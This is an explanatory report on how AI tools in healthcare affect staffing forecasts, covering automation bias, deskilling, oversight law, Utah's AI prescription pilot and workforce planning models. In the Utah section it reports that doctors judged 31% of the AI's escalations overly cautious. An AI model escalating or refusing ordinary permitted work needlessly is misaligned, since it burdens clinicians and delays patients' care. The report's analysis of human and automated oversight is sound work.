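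Experience only partly protects radiologists against wrong AI suggestions. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%. The researchers planted many more wrong suggestions than a working system would produce, so these figures do not show how many errors would reach patients.

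A low error rate may make checking harder, because someone who finds only one mistake in 100 drafts may start to skim them. Omissions are also difficult to see, as social workers find with their AI scribes. The person who signs off a draft often has a full clinic waiting, which leaves little time to check it.

Suppose staff under pressure spend one minute on each letter instead of two and catch only half of the errors. Under the same assumptions as before, the net saving doubles from one minute to two per letter, but 3,333 errors per 100,000 letters are never found. A manager who looks only at the time saved would think the service had improved. The service can detect the problem only by measuring how many errors its checkers catch, for example by planting known mistakes in a test queue.

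Clinicians can reduce automation bias by forming an opinion before they see the AI's suggestion. But a radiologist who does this for every scan saves almost no reading time, so a planner can't count the full time saving and also assume that every check is independent.

Software could also do some of the checking. A second model can read every output and send the doubtful ones to a person, which would make the "riskiest fifth" easier to find. If this works well, oversight time could fall a long way, which is the best reason to think that current checking times overstate future ones. But both models may make the same mistake, and a faulty update can repeat an error across thousands of letters, far more than a tired doctor would get wrong.

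### The Polish colonoscopy study

Checking also depends on staff still being able to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, where AI marks possible growths on the live video.

The usual measure of a doctor's skill at colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared this rate at four Polish centres in the three months before AI arrived and the three months after. They counted only the 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, so doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per 100, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

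The study's design does not rule out other explanations for the fall. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and three months is short enough that the season or a change in referrals could have affected the results. After the AI was introduced, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined with it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for several such differences, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

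A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
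|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the differences between the first and last phases was statistically significant. This study is better designed to answer the question than the Polish one, since every doctor went through the same phases, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the data are consistent with a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish fall. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Perhaps they never relied on it much, in which case using it would have done little to weaken their skills.

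The evidence for lost skill is therefore suggestive at best, and a planner should not base a large adjustment to the forecast on it. Regular practice without AI can still guard against the loss while giving up little of the time saved. If doctors handle one case in ten without AI, the adoption rate can't exceed 90%, and the average saving per letter in the earlier example falls from one minute to 0.9 minutes. Regular practice also lets the service keep running when the software fails.

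### How trainees learn when AI takes the simple cases

AI can make a beginner look much more skilled. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, five trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of examinations with AI and 27.2% without. The comparison covered only 114 examinations and was not randomised, but the gap is large.

Trainees can get better results with an AI tool without having learned more. In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors' gain was no longer statistically significant once they stopped using the AI. That result is uncertain because three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. All seven had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so it doesn't show what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day.

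Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, calls that possibility "never-skilling". Trainees who see the AI's answer first get fewer chances to struggle with a case, make a mistake and find out why. Beginners also learn what normal looks like from hundreds of normal images. If software clears most of those on its own, the remaining images are an unrepresentative sample to learn from.

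Wu proposes letting trainees read an image on their own before they see the AI's assessment, and discussing cases in which the AI was wrong. She also thinks AI could become a very good teacher, since it could search thousands of a trainee's readings for patterns in the mistakes. That may eventually save supervisors time, but for now a planner should assume that AI will add to their work.

Suppose every radiology trainee reads ten cases a day unaided, and a consultant spends two minutes per case comparing the trainee's reading with the AI's. Over 220 days, this takes 73 hours of consultant time per trainee. For the UK's 2,137 radiology trainees, it comes to almost 157,000 hours, or about 104 FTE consultants. That is 2.4% of the consultants in permanent NHS posts and a little over half of last year's growth. Consultants already spend some of this time teaching, so the added time would be smaller.

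A country that trains more people to prepare for an uncertain future needs more of this supervision at once. If it also uses software for the simple cases, it has to reserve some of them for trainees, which reduces the saving from replacing staff with software.

### What the law requires in Europe and the UK

The EU's AI Act, the best-known law on human oversight of AI, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

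These duties do not apply yet. Amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments were in force by late July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those that decide on access to essential services, from 2 December 2027. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, and the law firm Cooley lists medical devices among these products.

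Even then, the Act will require human oversight of a medical system in proportion to its risk, not human approval of every output. That oversight could mean monitoring the system and having the power to switch it off. Vara's software already has European approval to report normal mammograms without a radiologist. A planner in an EU country should therefore budget for trained overseers from 2028, but should not assume that the law will require a person to check every case.

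England's rules for scribes are stricter about individual outputs. NHS England tells hospitals to make sure users review and approve everything the scribe produces before anyone acts on it. Hospitals must also complete DCB0160, a clinical safety standard for organisations that introduce health software. This involves a safety case, a log of hazards and a plan for monitoring. Hospitals should collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. These rules still apply to suppliers during a pilot, which may last no more than four months.

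In separate advice for staff, NHS England says they are professionally responsible for the information an AI scribe collects on their behalf. The law firm Mills & Reeve also interprets the guidance as making clinicians accountable for the accuracy of the record. The hospital may be liable too, particularly if the supplier's contract or insurance doesn't cover a claim.

Practice lags behind these rules. Slides from BCS, the British professional body for computing, report that in a typical NHS trust three out of four digital tools that influence patient care do not demonstrate compliance with minimum legal or clinical safety requirements. If so, forecasts based on the oversight hours that hospitals record today would be too low, because full compliance would take more hours.

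### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI act with less review. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements so that the company Doctronic could run a pilot, and the federal drug regulator has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

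The pilot covers renewals of about 190 common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled drugs, new prescriptions and changes of dose. The AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor checks every decision after it is made. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

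Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription refills has so far saved little or no review time. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that a clinician still had to authorise every request, and that it had no robust evidence of benefits. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

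The early results come from the company's own doctors. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two doctors thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of them. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

These figures suggest that in the third phase, the AI would renew roughly 720 of every 1,000 requests and send 280 to a doctor. Doctors would also review a sample of 36 to 72 renewals, so they would handle 316 to 352 cases instead of 1,000. This cuts the number of cases doctors handle by about two thirds, not by the 90% to 95% that the sampling rate alone suggests. The saving in time would be smaller still if the escalated cases are the difficult ones. If the company stopped all the overly cautious escalations, doctors would handle about 230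 to 275 cases.

For about 22 of the 720 renewals, neither doctor would have found the decision appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. Checking a 5% to 10% sample would catch one or two of these, and only after the patient had received the medicine. The problems may well be minor, since none of the disagreements reported in the first months was rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk".

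In an April 2026 letter, doctors on the Utah Medical Board, the state's licensing board, objected to the principle. They argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment, because patients can otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce replied that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every refill, which addressed the immediate worry but not the objection to the later phases. Doctronic argues that doctors often renew these prescriptions without any contact with the patient, so the AI's questions may be more thorough than current practice. Both could be right, and comparing the AI's renewals with ordinary ones would help to settle the question.

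In October 2026 Utah added pilots for prescription refills, acne treatment and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot lets AI write a first prescription, with three stages of doctor review and prices from $4.99 a month (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). At that price, some customers will be people who would never have seen a doctor about their acne, so their prescriptions would add to the volume of care without saving any doctor's time.

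### Review rules as planning variables

For a planner, the main difference between these rules is the share of outputs that a person must check, and when.

| Use | Checked before use | Checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribes in England | All | Audit samples |
| Medical-device AI under the EU AI Act, from August 2028 | No fixed share | No fixed share |
| Utah renewals, phase one | All | Not needed |
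| Utah renewals, phase two | Escalated cases | All |
| Utah renewals, phase three | Escalated cases | 5% to 10% a month |

Any of these rows can change within the time it takes to train a nurse. The EU postponed its deadline for stand-alone systems by 16 months, weeks before the duties were due to start. Utah's agreement runs for 12 months with one possible extension, and either side can end it at any time. NHS England can also rewrite its guidance at any time. Good results could remove the need for full checking, and one serious accident could bring it back just as quickly.

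The forecast should therefore include the review rule as an input with at least two values. In the referral letter example, the same software saves 1.1 FTE before fixed costs if staff check everything, and 2.9 FTE if they check only the riskiest fifth.

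## Calculating a range of staffing needs: a worked example

The review rule is one of several uncertain inputs to a staffing forecast. A planner can combine these inputs in one formula and calculate the staff needed under several sets of assumptions.

### The extended formula

Without AI, the staff requirement is the volume of care times the time per case, divided by working time. An AI tool shortens some cases and adds checking to them, so the formula becomes:

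FTE needed = volume × (time per case − adoption × saving × realisation + adoption × oversight time) ÷ working time per FTE

| Term | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Cases per year | Service statistics, population projections |
| Time per case | Staff minutes per case without AI, including notes | Time studies, record logs |
| Adoption | Share of eligible cases in which staff use the tool | Usage logs |
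| Saving | Minutes saved in a case where staff use it | Trials with a comparison group |
| Realisation | Share of saved time turned into care or lower staffing | Counts of patients seen |
| Oversight time | Minutes of checking per case, if the saving does not already allow for them | Time studies, the review rule |
| Working time | Minutes a year that one FTE has for these cases | Contracts, leave, rosters |

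The realisation rate applies to the saving but not to the checking. A saved minute may come at a time when nobody can use it, but a minute of checking always takes up a minute of someone's day. The net effect of AI on an average case is therefore:

adoption × (saving × realisation − oversight time)

If the part in brackets is negative, the tool adds work, and wider use makes the shortage worse. The formula leaves out fixed work such as safety documents, which a planner has to add separately.

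### Choosing the values

The best large record of adoption outside North America is *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11.6 million visits to a Spanish hospital network over 16 months. Doctors could choose whether to use the network's AI scribe. The share of visits in which they used it rose from 2.7% in September 2024 to 31.6% in November 2025, then slipped to 30.6% in December. Of the 7,147 clinicians who tried it, about half used it more than 100 times. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports that doctors in an emergency department at Stanford used a scribe in 18.2% of 10,344 visits. A forecast for next year should therefore assume much lower adoption than one for ten years ahead.

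Most estimates of the time saved per visit are between one and three minutes. Rotenstein and colleagues found a saving of 16 minutes per eight hours of appointments, which is equivalent to one minute per half-hour visit, or 1.7 minutes in primary care. *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* reports that time spent in the health record fell by 2.0 minutes per appointment among scribe users and by 0.4 minutes among other clinicians, a difference of 1.6 minutes. *Beyond human ears* cites a study of 45 clinicians with a median saving of 2.6 minutes.

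In Spain, visits with the scribe were slightly longer than those without it, at 15.0 minutes against 14.7. Doctors may have chosen the scribe for more complicated patients, and in the summer of 2025 visits with it were shorter. But the Spanish figures are not evidence that the scribe saves much time during the visit itself.

A scribe cannot save more time than doctors spend on documentation. Rotenstein and colleagues cite an average of 2.3 hours of documentation per eight hours of patient care, or 8.6 minutes per half-hour visit. Saving six minutes would cut documentation time by 70%, which is possible if drafts become good enough to sign with few changes. Software that also prepares orders or summarises old records could save time elsewhere in the visit.

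The assumed working hours per FTE get less attention than the assumed effect of AI, but can change a forecast more. *Improving the planning of the GP workforce in Australia* (Laurence and Karnon, 2016) uses 1,760 consulting hours per FTE, based on 44 weeks of 40 hours. A service that sets aside time for meetings and teaching might have only 1,500. Using 1,760 hours for that service would underestimate the staff it needs by about 15%, whatever the forecast assumes about AI.

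### An outpatient service in ten years

An invented outpatient service provides 400,000 visits a year. Each takes 30 minutes of a clinician's time, including notes, and one FTE has 90,000 minutes (1,500 hours) a year for visits. The service needs:

400,000 × 30 ÷ 90,000 = 133 FTE

Demand grows by 2% a year. After ten years, the volume is 400,000 × 1.02¹⁰, or about 487,600 visits. Without AI, the service then needs:

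487,600 × 30 ÷ 90,000 = 163 FTE

In the central case, clinicians use an AI tool in 80% of visits. It saves three minutes each time, the service puts half of that to use, and checking takes half a minute:

- Time saved and used: 0.80 × 3 × 0.50 = 1.2 minutes per visit
- Time spent checking: 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.4 minutes per visit
- New time per visit: 30 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 29.2 minutes
- Staff needed: 487,600 × 29.2 ÷ 90,000 = 158 FTE

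Although the tool saves three minutes when clinicians use it, the average visit takes only 0.8 minutes less staff time. The service needs four or five fewer FTE than it would without AI, but still 25 more than today. At 2% growth, the saving delays the need for more staff by about 16 months.

Two other cases use the same formula. In the high-saving case, the tool is much better and the service reorganises its appointments around it. In the low-saving case, the tool barely helps, checking is slow, and easier access leads to 5% more visits.

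| | Visits | Saved and used (minutes) | Checking (minutes) | Time per visit (minutes) | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 487,600 | 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 163 |
| Central | 487,600 | 0.80 × 3 × 0.50 = 1.20 | 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 29.2 | 158 |
| High saving | 487,600 | 0.95 × 6 × 0.90 = 5.13 | 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.29 | 25.2 | 136 |
| Low saving, 5% more visits | 512,000 | 0.60 × 1 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 | 30.3 | 172 |

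Even in the high-saving case, the service would need slightly more staff than it has today. It would have to cut the time per visit by 5.4 minutes, or 18%, to offset ten years of 2% growth. In the low-saving case, the service would need 164 FTE even without the extra visits, one more than if it had not bought the tool.

All of these cases assume assistance. With substitution, AI might handle a quarter of the visits alone, apart from three minutes of staff review for each. The planner calculates the two groups of visits separately:

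- Visits with a clinician: 0.75 × 487,600 × 30 = 10.97 million minutes
- Visits handled by AI: 0.25 × 487,600 × 3 = 0.37 million minutes
- Staff needed: 11.34 million ÷ 90,000 = 126 FTE

This is the only case in which the service needs fewer staff than today. AI saves 37 FTE, compared with 26 in the high-saving case, even though it doesn't help with the remaining visits. But this assumes that the visits AI takes over would have taken as long as the rest. If they are the easy ones and would have taken 20 minutes each, the other visits average 33.3 minutes and the service needs 140 FTE. The calculation also assumes that every visit AI handles would otherwise have been with a clinician.

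### Induced demand

Someone with a cough who would not have waited a week for an appointment may well use an app the same day. This induced demand raises the volume in the formula, and a 2.7% increase would cancel the whole saving in the central case.

The best measurements come from telemedicine, which also made it easier to see a doctor. They vary enormously.

| Study | What it found |
|---|---|
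| US patients with acute respiratory illness, 2011 to 2013 | 88% of phone and video visits were new use |
| Young adults in Sweden | 54% to 55% of online consultations were new use |
| US Medicare patients, 2021 and 2022 | About 17% of telemedicine visits were new use |
| US Medicare patients, 2019 to 2024 | No rise in total visits |

The highest figure comes from *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (2017), which used insurance claims for more than 300,000 patients and found that only 12% of telehealth visits replaced a visit to another provider. Patient Care Online's *Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine Replaces About Half of In-Person Visits Among Young Adults* (2026) reports the Swedish result and describes the additional demand as low-risk.

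The Medicare studies cover telemedicine from patients' usual health systems. *The Impact of Telemedicine on Medicare Utilization, Spending, and Quality, 2019–22* (Nakamoto et al., 2024) compared the quarter of systems that used telemedicine most with the quarter that used it least. Patients of the systems that used it most had 2.2% more outpatient visits in total, but 2.7% fewer emergency visits. mHealthIntelligence's *Telehealth use led to modest care improvements, spending increases* reports an estimate that 83.3% of the telemedicine visits replaced in-person visits.

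Gavin's *With telehealth coverage on the brink* describes a University of Michigan study of nearly 539 million appointments, which found no increase in total visits after telemedicine became widely available. This is good evidence against a large increase in use, but it does not rule out a rise in demand. If doctors' schedules are already full, total visits can't rise, and extra demand leads to longer waits.

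The studies probably differ largely because of who offers the service. A company that sells single consultations to anyone with a phone attracts people with minor illnesses, while a clinic that moves some of its own appointments to video mostly sees the same patients as before. An AI service open to the public is more like the company than the clinic.

This greatly affects the substitution case. If AI handles the same 121,900 consultations but only 45% of them replace a visit to a clinician, as in Sweden, the service needs 148 FTE instead of 126. If only 12% replace a visit, it needs 162, which is almost as many as without AI. AI usage would be high, but clinicians would have nearly as many patients as before.

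AI can also create work by finding more abnormalities, as it does with chest X-rays. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,356 patients at four hospitals in Taiwan. Software that marks possible growths lengthened the inspection of the bowel by 0.8 minutes and raised the share of patients due for another colonoscopy in three to five years from 7.2% to 10.4%, or 32 more per 1,000 patients. The extra growths were mostly tiny, and the number of advanced growths found did not rise. The share due back in exactly three years did not change significantly, so the effect on workload depends on which follow-up guideline a country uses.

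More visits do not always mean induced demand. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors with an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, had 0.80 more visits a week than they would otherwise have had. The doctors were not required to see more patients, and may have used the saved time to see people who were already waiting. In that case, the extra visits belong in the realisation rate, and a planner who also adds them to the volume would count them twice. The result also does not independently confirm the increase that Rotenstein and colleagues found, because the same university was one of their five centres.

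### Clearing a backlog or creating new use

When a service gets faster, its number of visits may rise because it is working through a waiting list. This looks like induced demand in the yearly statistics, but it affects staffing differently because the rise ends once the backlog is cleared.

Suppose the outpatient service has a backlog of 40,000 visits and clears it over two years. The additional 20,000 visits a year require 6.7 FTE for those two years only. Induced demand of 5% requires 8.1 FTE in year ten and continues after that. Overtime or temporary staff can cover the backlog. The induced demand may justify more training places, but the backlog does not, because it would be gone before the trainees qualified.

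Referral dates help to separate backlog from new use. Patients referred before the service adopted the tool belong to the backlog. If new referrals per 1,000 residents then rise faster than ageing and illness can explain, the service is probably attracting new use. A shrinking waiting list with steady referrals suggests that the service is only clearing its backlog.

New use may be care that people should already have had. Laurence and Karnon distinguish utilisation (the services people use now), demand (what they would use if access were as good as possible) and need (what they would use if everyone for whom treatment is appropriate received it). An AI service that reaches people with untreated depression creates new use and meets a need. New use raises the staff requirement whether or not it meets a need, but a government may want to pay for the kind that does and discourage other kinds.

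Laurence and Karnon also tested three standards for how much GP care people in South Australia should get. With the 2003 rates of use as the standard, the state needed fewer GPs than it had. With the 2013 rates, the model's estimate matched the actual number. When the standard assumed that needs rose over time in each age group, the state needed more GPs than it had.

### Changing one term at a time

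A sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions matter most. The planner starts from the central case, changes one term to a low and a high value, and leaves the others alone.

| Term changed | Values tried | FTE needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand growth per year | 1% and 3% | 143 and 174 | 31 |
| Saving per visit | 6 minutes and 1 minute | 152 and 163 | 11 |
| Realisation | 90% and 20% | 153 and 162 | 9 |
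| Induced demand | 0 and 5% | 158 and 166 | 8 |
| Checking per visit | 0.3 minutes and 1 minute | 157 and 160 | 3 |
| Adoption | 95% and 60% | 157 and 159 | 2 |

Raising or lowering demand growth by one percentage point changes the forecast more than changing any assumption about AI. A planner with a month to improve the forecast should probably spend much of it on the demand projection. Among the AI assumptions, the size of the saving and what happens to it deserve far more study than the adoption rate.

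That last conclusion holds only near the central case, where each use of the tool saves a net minute. In the high-saving case, each use saves 5.1 minutes, and raising adoption from 60% to 95% reduces the staffing need by almost 10 FTE instead of 2. Planners would miss this if they changed only one term at a time, because the effect of each term depends on the others.

### Drawing all the terms at random

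Random simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, varies all the terms at once. The planner sets a lowest, most likely and highest value for each term. A computer then picks a random value for each, favouring values near the most likely one, and records the formula's result. It repeats this thousands of times.

One draw might give demand growth of 1.6%, induced demand of 1%, adoption of 72%, a saving of 4.1 minutes, realisation of 35% and checking of 0.6 minutes. The volume is then 473,500 visits, the time per visit is 30 − 1.03 + 0.43 = 29.4 minutes, and the service needs 155 FTE.

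If each input varies across its range in the sensitivity table, with its central value most likely, the staffing estimates average about 160 FTE, and about 80% of them fall between 150 and 170. The average is higher than the central case because induced demand can only add visits in this example. Demand growth accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the estimates.

The terms are linked, but this simple version draws each one independently, so a poor tool is as likely as a good one to be widely adopted. Rotenstein and colleagues found that clinicians who used the scribe more saved more time, perhaps because people keep using a tool that works for them. A good tool should also need less checking, and larger blocks of saved time are easier to turn into appointments.

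Ignoring these links makes the forecast look too certain, because a bad draw for one term tends to cancel a good draw for another. With demand growth fixed at 2% and no induced demand, independent draws put the middle 80% of estimates for AI's effect within a range of about 8 FTE. If the computer instead draws the quality of the tool first and sets all four AI terms to match, the range almost doubles, running from half a post added to nearly 15 posts saved. The true width is probably somewhere between the two.

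Links between assumptions can also narrow the range. If a faster service attracts more patients, large time savings come with high induced demand. Adding 5% more visits to the high-saving case raises the staffing need from 136 FTE to 143. This link is weaker than the others because a tool that saves clinicians little time can still attract patients if it makes booking easier, as in the low-saving case.

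The simulation covers only what the planner has put in the model, however many draws it runs. It would hardly ever give an answer as low as 126 FTE, because it has no term for AI handling visits on its own. The planner has to add that possibility as a separate scenario.

### England's Robust Workforce Planning Framework

The best-known method for building such scenarios is the Robust Workforce Planning Framework, which tests policies against several possible futures instead of trying to predict one. It comes from the Centre for Workforce Intelligence, a national body that advised on England's health workforce from July 2010 to March 2016 (Willis, Cave and Kunc, 2018, *Strategic workforce planning in healthcare*).

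*Robust workforce planning for the English medical workforce* (Willis, Woodward and Cave, 2013) describes how the Centre used the four stages in 2012 to advise on the number of medical and dental students.

1. Horizon scanning collects developments that could affect the workforce, from technology to politics. Some, such as ageing, are fairly certain.

2. Scenario generation picks out forces that are both important and uncertain. Two groups of forces with two outcomes each give four scenarios, which workshops turn into stories about the future. Experts then put numbers to them through expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates.

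3. Workforce modelling projects supply and demand to 2040 in each scenario. The Centre's demand calculation included changes in productivity, for example from new technology. It also ran random simulations within a scenario and drew the results as a fan that widens over time.

4. Policy analysis tries out each policy in every scenario. Chamberland-Rowe, Simkin and Bourgeault (2021), in *An integrated primary care workforce planning toolkit at the regional level*, who adapted the framework for Toronto, call a policy robust if it gives good results in a high proportion of the possible futures.

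The 2012 exercise led to a cut of 2%, or 120 students a year, in England's medical school intake from 2013. Another review was due in 2014. The health department and the university funding council, which set the intakes, left dental places unchanged for now because the modelling had shown that the data were poor. The Centre also found that changing productivity or the leaving rate by 1% a year took effect much faster than changing the student intake. Consultants take so long to train that the 2013 cut will not affect their number until about 2028.

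A later Belgian study, *Managing uncertainty in forecasting health workforce demand* (Benahmed, Lefèvre and Stordeur, 2023), shows the first two stages in more detail. It examined how many midwives the country would need. A survey produced 101 suggestions for factors to add to the existing model. Workshop participants kept 77, merged them into 12 groups and placed each group on a chart of impact against uncertainty. From the ten groups with the most impact, the researchers derived two questions: whether midwives or specialists would lead care, and whether care would centre on hospitals. Experts supplied missing figures, such as the length of a first antenatal session (52 minutes).

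| Scenario | Demand for midwives in 2026, compared with 2016 | In 2041 |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends | +7.1% | +9.6% |
| Gynaecologists lead, midwives do more | +11.4% | +20.5% |
| Midwives lead, mostly in hospitals | +12.0% | +24.6% |
| Midwives lead, mostly outside hospitals | +17.4% | +30.4% |

All three alternatives to current trends would require more midwives. That may be right, but it may also reflect who was on the panel, since 22 of the 34 experts who supplied figures were midwives and only three were gynaecologists. Benahmed and colleagues accept that other experts might have produced other scenarios. The scenarios in a similar Dutch exercise that they cite ranged from 21% fewer midwives in training to 31% more. A panel on AI would be skewed in the same way if all its members sold the software or if they all feared for their jobs.

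For the outpatient service, the two questions could be whether AI only assists staff or also handles visits alone, and whether easier access increases demand.

| FTE needed in ten years | No induced demand | 5% induced demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists, as in the central case | 158 | 166 |
| AI handles a quarter of visits | 126 | 132 |

Willis, Woodward and Cave suggest scoring a plan by how far it misses the ideal in each scenario. A plan to employ 158 FTE misses by 0, 8, 32 and 26 FTE in the four scenarios, and a plan to employ 145 misses by 13, 21, 19 and 13. The average miss is 16.5 FTE for both. But the worst miss is 32 for the first plan and 21 for the second, so a planner who mainly wants to avoid a large error would choose 145. This method treats a surplus and a shortage of the same size as equally bad, although most patients would consider a shortage worse.

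### Signs of a bad model

An inadequate model is easiest to recognise when it gives only one answer. Willis's *Applying scenario methods to health and social care workforce planning* shows the single supply line and single demand line that the Centre used to produce, running to 2040, with the question "Do we trust this?" For the outpatient service, a single figure of 158 FTE would hide a range from 126 to 172. Three scenarios that differ only in population growth are little better, because they all make the same assumption about AI.

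Double-counted savings are harder to find. A model might shorten each visit because of AI and then apply a general productivity gain that already includes the effect of the same tool. In the central case, counting the 1.2 realised minutes again would lower the requirement from 158 FTE to 152, more than doubling the apparent benefit of AI. A reviewer should ask for a list of every place where technology lowers the staff requirement, with the source of each figure.

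A model that leaves out oversight time can get the direction of the effect wrong. The omission lowers the central staffing estimate by only 2 FTE, but in the low-saving case it makes the tool appear to shorten the average visit by 0.3 minutes when it actually lengthens it by 0.3.

Even careful workforce projections often assume that technology will stay the same. *Future gaps in the public provision of health services in Austria* follows the Robust Workforce Planning Framework but holds the number of cases per specialist constant from 2022 to 2035. The Belgian study keeps the length of antenatal sessions the same until 2041. Both are reasonable baselines, but neither can show how AI would change the number of staff a government needs. Chamberland-Rowe and colleagues attribute much of the inaccuracy in workforce projections to planners assuming that present conditions will continue.

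Planners can include AI in a model and still assume that the tools will not change between 2026 and 2036. The Spanish network updated its scribe's speech recognition and language model several times during the 16-month study. A ten-year forecast should therefore give the date of the evidence behind each AI value and include at least one scenario with much better software.

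## Testing the productivity assumption behind a national plan

Few national planners have adoption rates and minutes saved for every service. They usually take a shortcut and assume that staff will become more productive by a fixed percentage each year:

staff needed after n years = staff today × ((1 + demand growth) ÷ (1 + productivity growth))ⁿ

If demand grows by 3% a year and productivity by 1%, staff numbers have to grow by about 2% a year. The productivity rate combines any effect of AI with the effects of better buildings, new staff roles and changes in how hospitals work. In England, hundreds of thousands of posts depend on this rate.

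### The 2023 plan

NHS England's Long Term Workforce Plan, published in June 2023, projected that the NHS would grow from 1.4 million full-time equivalent staff in 2021-22 to between 2.3 and 2.4 million in 2036-37. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, then checked the calculations and published its findings in *NHS England's modelling for the Long Term Workforce Plan* (2024).

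NHS England had assumed productivity gains of 1.5% a year up to 2024-25, none for the next two years and 0.8% a year from 2027-28. Together, these gains would make staff about 13% more productive by 2036-37. Without them, the same amount of care would take roughly 300,000 more full-time equivalent staff.

The auditors thought some of the assumptions were optimistic. Productivity in English health care had risen by about 0.7% a year before the pandemic, but it started falling after 2017-18 and dropped by 26% in 2020-21. The model also treated newly qualified workers as equal to experienced ones, although the plan would bring many new graduates into the NHS. It assumed that the NHS would stop recruiting doctors from abroad in the mid-2030s, which the auditors called unreasonable.

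The auditors could reproduce the central model's results and found its code to be of good quality. But NHS England's analysts did the last stage by hand, adjusting training places and overseas recruitment in spreadsheets until supply matched demand. They did not record each adjustment, so the auditors could not fully reproduce the published figures. Outsiders had no way to work out how a lower productivity rate would change the number of medical school places.

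NHS England also published too narrow a range of scenarios. It tested productivity rates of 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.93% for the later years. Over ten years, the difference between the lowest and highest rates is just under 80,000 staff, or about 3% of the planned workforce. It published only one scenario for demand growth, in which A&E attendances rise from 23 million to 41 million.

The text of the plan gave a productivity figure of 1.5% to 2% a year, much higher than the model's. NHS England explained to the auditors how it had arrived at the higher figure.

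| Source of the gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Technology and better buildings | 0.5% to 1% |
| Better organised hospital care | 0.4% |
| The same care in cheaper settings | 0.2% |
| New roles that cost less per FTE | 0.2% |
| Adjusting to life with COVID-19 | 0.2% |

Some of these gains reduce costs but not the number of staff needed. A new role that costs less per FTE lowers the pay bill, but the NHS still has to recruit someone to fill it. NHS England internally called the 1.5% to 2% assumption "highly ambitious" and made it conditional on several things, including doubling NHS spending on digital services.

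### Fewer staff than projected

In July 2025 a new government changed direction. In *Fit for the Future* (2025), its ten-year health plan, the Department of Health and Social Care accepted that by 2035 the NHS would have fewer staff than the 2023 plan had projected, though that could still be more than today. Those staff would be better treated and better trained, according to a passage quoted in the GP magazine Pulse. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, expected "big productivity gains" from new technology and promised a matching workforce plan for that autumn, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Streeting pledges autumn workforce plan as MPs discuss ten-year health plan* reports.

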